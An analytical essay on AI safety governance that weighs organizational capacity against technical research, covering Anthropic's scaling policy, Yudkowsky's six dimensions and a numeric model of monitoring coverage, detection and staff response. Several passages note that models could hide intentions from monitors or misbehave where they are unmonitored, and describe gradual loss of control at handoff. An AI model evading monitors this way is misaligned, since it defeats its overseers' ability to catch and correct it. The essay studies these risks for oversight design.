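Suppose that a safety check delays a release by two weeks. The delay costs a company $200 million if its rival does not wait, but $20 million if both wait. A company that values the check at $50 million will skip it, although it would support a law requiring every company to do the check. Better management does not change these amounts. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that industry insiders said the race for AI supremacy may be impossible to reconcile with safety.

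Anthropic's experience is good evidence for this view. In February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and reviewed what the policy had achieved since 2023. The policy had led staff to build better filters against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's announcement. But Anthropic expected that it might need help from governments or other companies to provide some of the safeguards for more capable models. For example, the research organization RAND considers it "currently not possible" to protect a model's files against priority operations by the most capable state hackers.

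The old policy had committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. According to GovAI, Anthropic dropped that commitment because it now thought that some of its promises made sense only if competitors matched them, but it did not lower any existing safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. The internal rules therefore worked while they were manageable, but Anthropic dropped the pause commitment before it became very burdensome.

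Karnofsky, who by then was working on the policy at Anthropic, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One critic replied that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky answered that the aim had always been to build agreement that would lead to regulation, and that political will to slow AI down had fallen well short of many people's hopes. The post includes the sentence "We can't leave this up to the companies", which the critics wished had been more prominent.

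Later events are more encouraging. In September 2026 Amodei called for AI developers to slow improvements to their models' capabilities, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed the call. Millar (2026), in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*, found the statements by Altman and Amodei full of contradictions. But Anthropic paused general releases of new advanced models at the end of November, so company leaders can sometimes make large sacrifices. They were under heavy public scrutiny at the time, which is also a form of outside pressure.

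Regulators in turn need technical research and competent companies. Anthropic had hoped that governments would act when a model crossed one of its danger thresholds, but its staff often could not tell whether a model had done so. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. A slower laboratory study gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Better evaluations would make it easier to argue for a law, but a legal duty to investigate every serious alert would achieve little at a company with nobody able to investigate.

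### What Yudkowsky asks of an AI project

Yudkowsky considers the technical problem the harder one, but he still asks more of an AI company's management than most safety frameworks do. His 2017 document *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* describes what a project would need before a researcher could join it in good conscience.

| Dimension | What Yudkowsky counts as adequate |
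|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Everyone in charge, including the whole board, understands how difficult and dangerous alignment is |
| Closure | Everyone agrees to keep dangerous ideas secret, and staff share them only with people who need them |
| Security | Even a major government could not steal the code unnoticed without an unusual effort |
| Commitment to the common good | Leaders put avoiding harm to humanity ahead of other things that seem like good ideas |
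| Alignment mindset | The technical lead can invent new safety measures and has almost unlimited influence in the organization |
| Resources | The project is two years ahead of everyone else |

Of Yudkowsky's six dimensions, only the alignment mindset is mainly about technique, and even there he wants a technical lead with the power to insist. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only recommend. Yudkowsky still thinks this mindset is the hardest of the six to obtain, because people who lack it cannot easily tell who has it, and nobody has written instructions for acquiring it. On this account, a badly run project will fail, but good management cannot make up for missing insight. Byrnes, who also stresses technical understanding, cites Yudkowsky's document when arguing that AI companies lack the capability, culture and time for rigorous engineering.

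Some of these demands conflict with other safety practices. Keeping information within small groups makes it harder to steal, but can also keep it from people who need it. The leaders of OpenAI's response on July 5 did not know about the agents' message board because other staff had not told them. A company that adopted Yudkowsky's rules on secrecy would need a separate way to pass on safety warnings.

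### Would a one-time solution make capacity unnecessary?

Even if researchers found a method that solved alignment, an organization would still have to choose it, check it and apply it. Choosing it would be hard because researchers disagree about which existing alignment research is good, as Carlsmith points out in an essay on automating that research. To check the method, the organization would need people willing to report a flaw in something its schedule depended on. Applying it might mean retraining a model that was nearly ready for release.

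Yudkowsky doubts that researchers could write down a complete scheme and hand it to a brilliant programmer. He thinks some of its ideas would turn out to be wrong or missing, and somebody would have to notice before the system failed. He also expects that running the first such AI safely would take "a continuing major effort at supervision". So someone can reject the ongoing-management view and still think that organizational capacity matters.

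How long organizational capacity has to last depends on whether someone expects alignment to be solved soon or managed for decades. Suppose an organization has a 2% chance each year of a lapse that ends in disaster. The risk adds up to about 6% over three years and 45% over thirty. Halving the yearly risk would cut the total by about 3 percentage points over three years, but by 19 over thirty. Someone who expects a solution soon should pay for things that work quickly, such as an on-call team with clear authority to stop work. Slow work, such as changing a company's culture or building an auditing profession, is a much better investment for someone who expects to manage alignment for decades.

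### A model with three factors

A simple model shows how technical and organizational work depend on each other. Suppose that a company stops a dangerous event only if it monitors the activity, its monitor detects the danger, and its staff then act in time:

share stopped = share of activity monitored × detection rate × chance that staff act

The numbers in this table are illustrative and do not describe any real company.

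| Situation | Monitored | Detection | Staff act | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Company A:** good detector, weak organization | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 22.5% |
| A with a better detector | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 24.8% |
| A with wider coverage | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 40.5% |
| A with wider coverage and more reliable staff | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 72.9% |
| **Company B:** strong organization, poor detector | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 9.0% |
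| B with perfect coverage and staff | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 10.0% |
| B with a better detector | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 45.1% |

Company A cannot get above 25% by improving its detector, because half the activity is unmonitored and staff ignore half the alerts. Similarly, OpenAI had useful monitors before the Hugging Face breach but did not run them on the evaluations that went wrong. Company B has almost nothing to gain from better management. The same would be true of a company whose models had learned to hide their intentions from its monitors.

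Coverage and staff response also depend partly on technical work. Engineers may have to do a lot of work to connect a monitor to another system, and a detector that explains its evidence clearly could make staff more willing to act.

Measuring the three factors separately and multiplying their averages can also give the wrong answer, because the factors may not be independent. Suppose Company A widens its coverage to 90% of activity, but only 30% of dangerous events happen in that activity. It will stop 13.5% of dangerous events, instead of the 40.5% in the table. A model that can identify which activity is monitored could cause this by misbehaving elsewhere.

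Detection and staff response can affect each other too. If Company A raises its detection rate from 0.9 to 0.99 by making the detector more sensitive, it will also get more false alarms. If tired staff then act on only 40% of real alerts instead of 50%, the company will stop 19.8% of dangerous events, down from 22.5%.

The model leaves out one of the main aims of technical research, which is to make dangerous events rarer. If Company A has 100 such events a year, about 78 get through. Wider coverage would reduce that to about 60. A training method that halved the number of events would reduce it to about 39, with no change in how the company was run. To get the same result through organization alone, the company would have to raise both coverage and staff response from 50% to about 82.5%.

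### Total importance and the next dollar

If any of the three factors is zero, the company stops nothing. In that sense all three are equally important, but a funder or manager deciding what to pay for needs to know what the next dollar or hire would change.

At Company A, one more percentage point of coverage or staff response stops another 0.45% of dangerous events, while one more point of detection stops another 0.25%. Research on detection is therefore the better investment only if a point of detection costs less than about 56% of the price of a point of coverage. At Company B, one more point of detection stops 9.5 times as many dangerous events as one more point of coverage.

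Many companies can use the same research method, an advantage that these figures don't include. If ten companies like Company A each had 100 dangerous events a year, widening coverage at one of them would stop 18 more events. The better detector would stop only 2.25 more at each company, but 22.5 more if all ten used it. It would stop more events than the wider coverage if at least nine companies adopted it.

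Money usually goes further in areas that others neglect. Stelling and colleagues found little about risk culture in most companies' safety frameworks. Most frameworks at least mention leaders' commitment to managing risk, but even on that measure Meta and Google DeepMind each scored 10%. However, a company may do more than its framework says, and neglect does not prove that money would help. *Unsafe at any AUC* argues that an override will not hold unless a company's leaders have decided in advance to accept a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe, and no grant can make them decide that.

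It is harder to move people between the two kinds of work than to move money. A researcher who can find hidden aims in a model would waste that skill organizing shift handovers, and a former airline safety manager could not take over the research. So a company should compare the actual candidates for its next post, and a person choosing a career should give heavy weight to which work they can do well.

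The best investment also depends on how much time and cooperation is available. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes situations that range from ten years of strong international cooperation to a small team working with little support inside one company. Ten years would be enough for slow reforms to produce results. If the leading company has only a two-to-nine-month lead to use for safety, it needs the ability to pause but has no time to build it from nothing. The small team would depend mostly on already developed techniques that need few resources.

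The events of 2026 suggest that better coverage and response are the more urgent investments for the leading companies. OpenAI's agents wrote openly about what they were doing, and staff saw several warnings, so the company was closer to Company A. But a company can move from A to B without any organizational change if its next model is better at hiding what it is doing. Research on detecting deception may take years, so funders cannot wait until a company is in B's position to fund it.

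### When AI does the research

AI that does alignment research could make technical progress much easier. Carlsmith wants companies to aim for AI that can safely do this research at least as well as the best human experts. He is more hopeful about work that people can check with experiments or formal proofs than about conceptual work, which they mostly have to judge by reasoning.

Checking becomes more important as AI produces more research. Suppose a company's staff can check 20 results a week. If AI produces 25, five go unchecked, but if it produces 500, 480 do. The company then has to decide whether to wait, hire more people or trust the results, and its rivals may not be waiting. The AI2040 roadmap predicts that human understanding will become the bottleneck. Beyond a certain point, a smarter AI would not get more safety research done, because the company would have to hold it back until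 people could follow its work.

Carlsmith also warns that a company could have AI capable of doing the research and still fail because it gave the work too little time, computing power, staff or attention from its leaders. Carlsmith's answer is simply that companies have to put in the effort and make the time, which means holding back on building more capable AI. Raemon wanted companies to develop the ability to do these things.

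AI may make organizational work easier too. It could follow what hundreds of teams are doing and connect a warning from one with a strange result from another. One of Anthropic's published goals is to keep central records of all its critical AI development and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by people and models. At OpenAI, a system like that might have alerted the leaders of the July 5 response to the message board. But if the AI has the same faults as the models it monitors, it may miss what they hide, so people still need to check some of the records.

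Human organizations may matter less once AI takes over most of this work. The roadmap calls this point the handoff, after which AI would manage both safety research and strategy. It recommends that companies choose that moment deliberately, after checking that the AI is aligned and competent enough. It predicts that companies will instead make their AI more capable too quickly and gradually lose control of the work as people become too slow to follow it. A company needs its organization to be strongest before the handoff, while people can still refuse to go ahead. That period may have begun, since METR thought Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.
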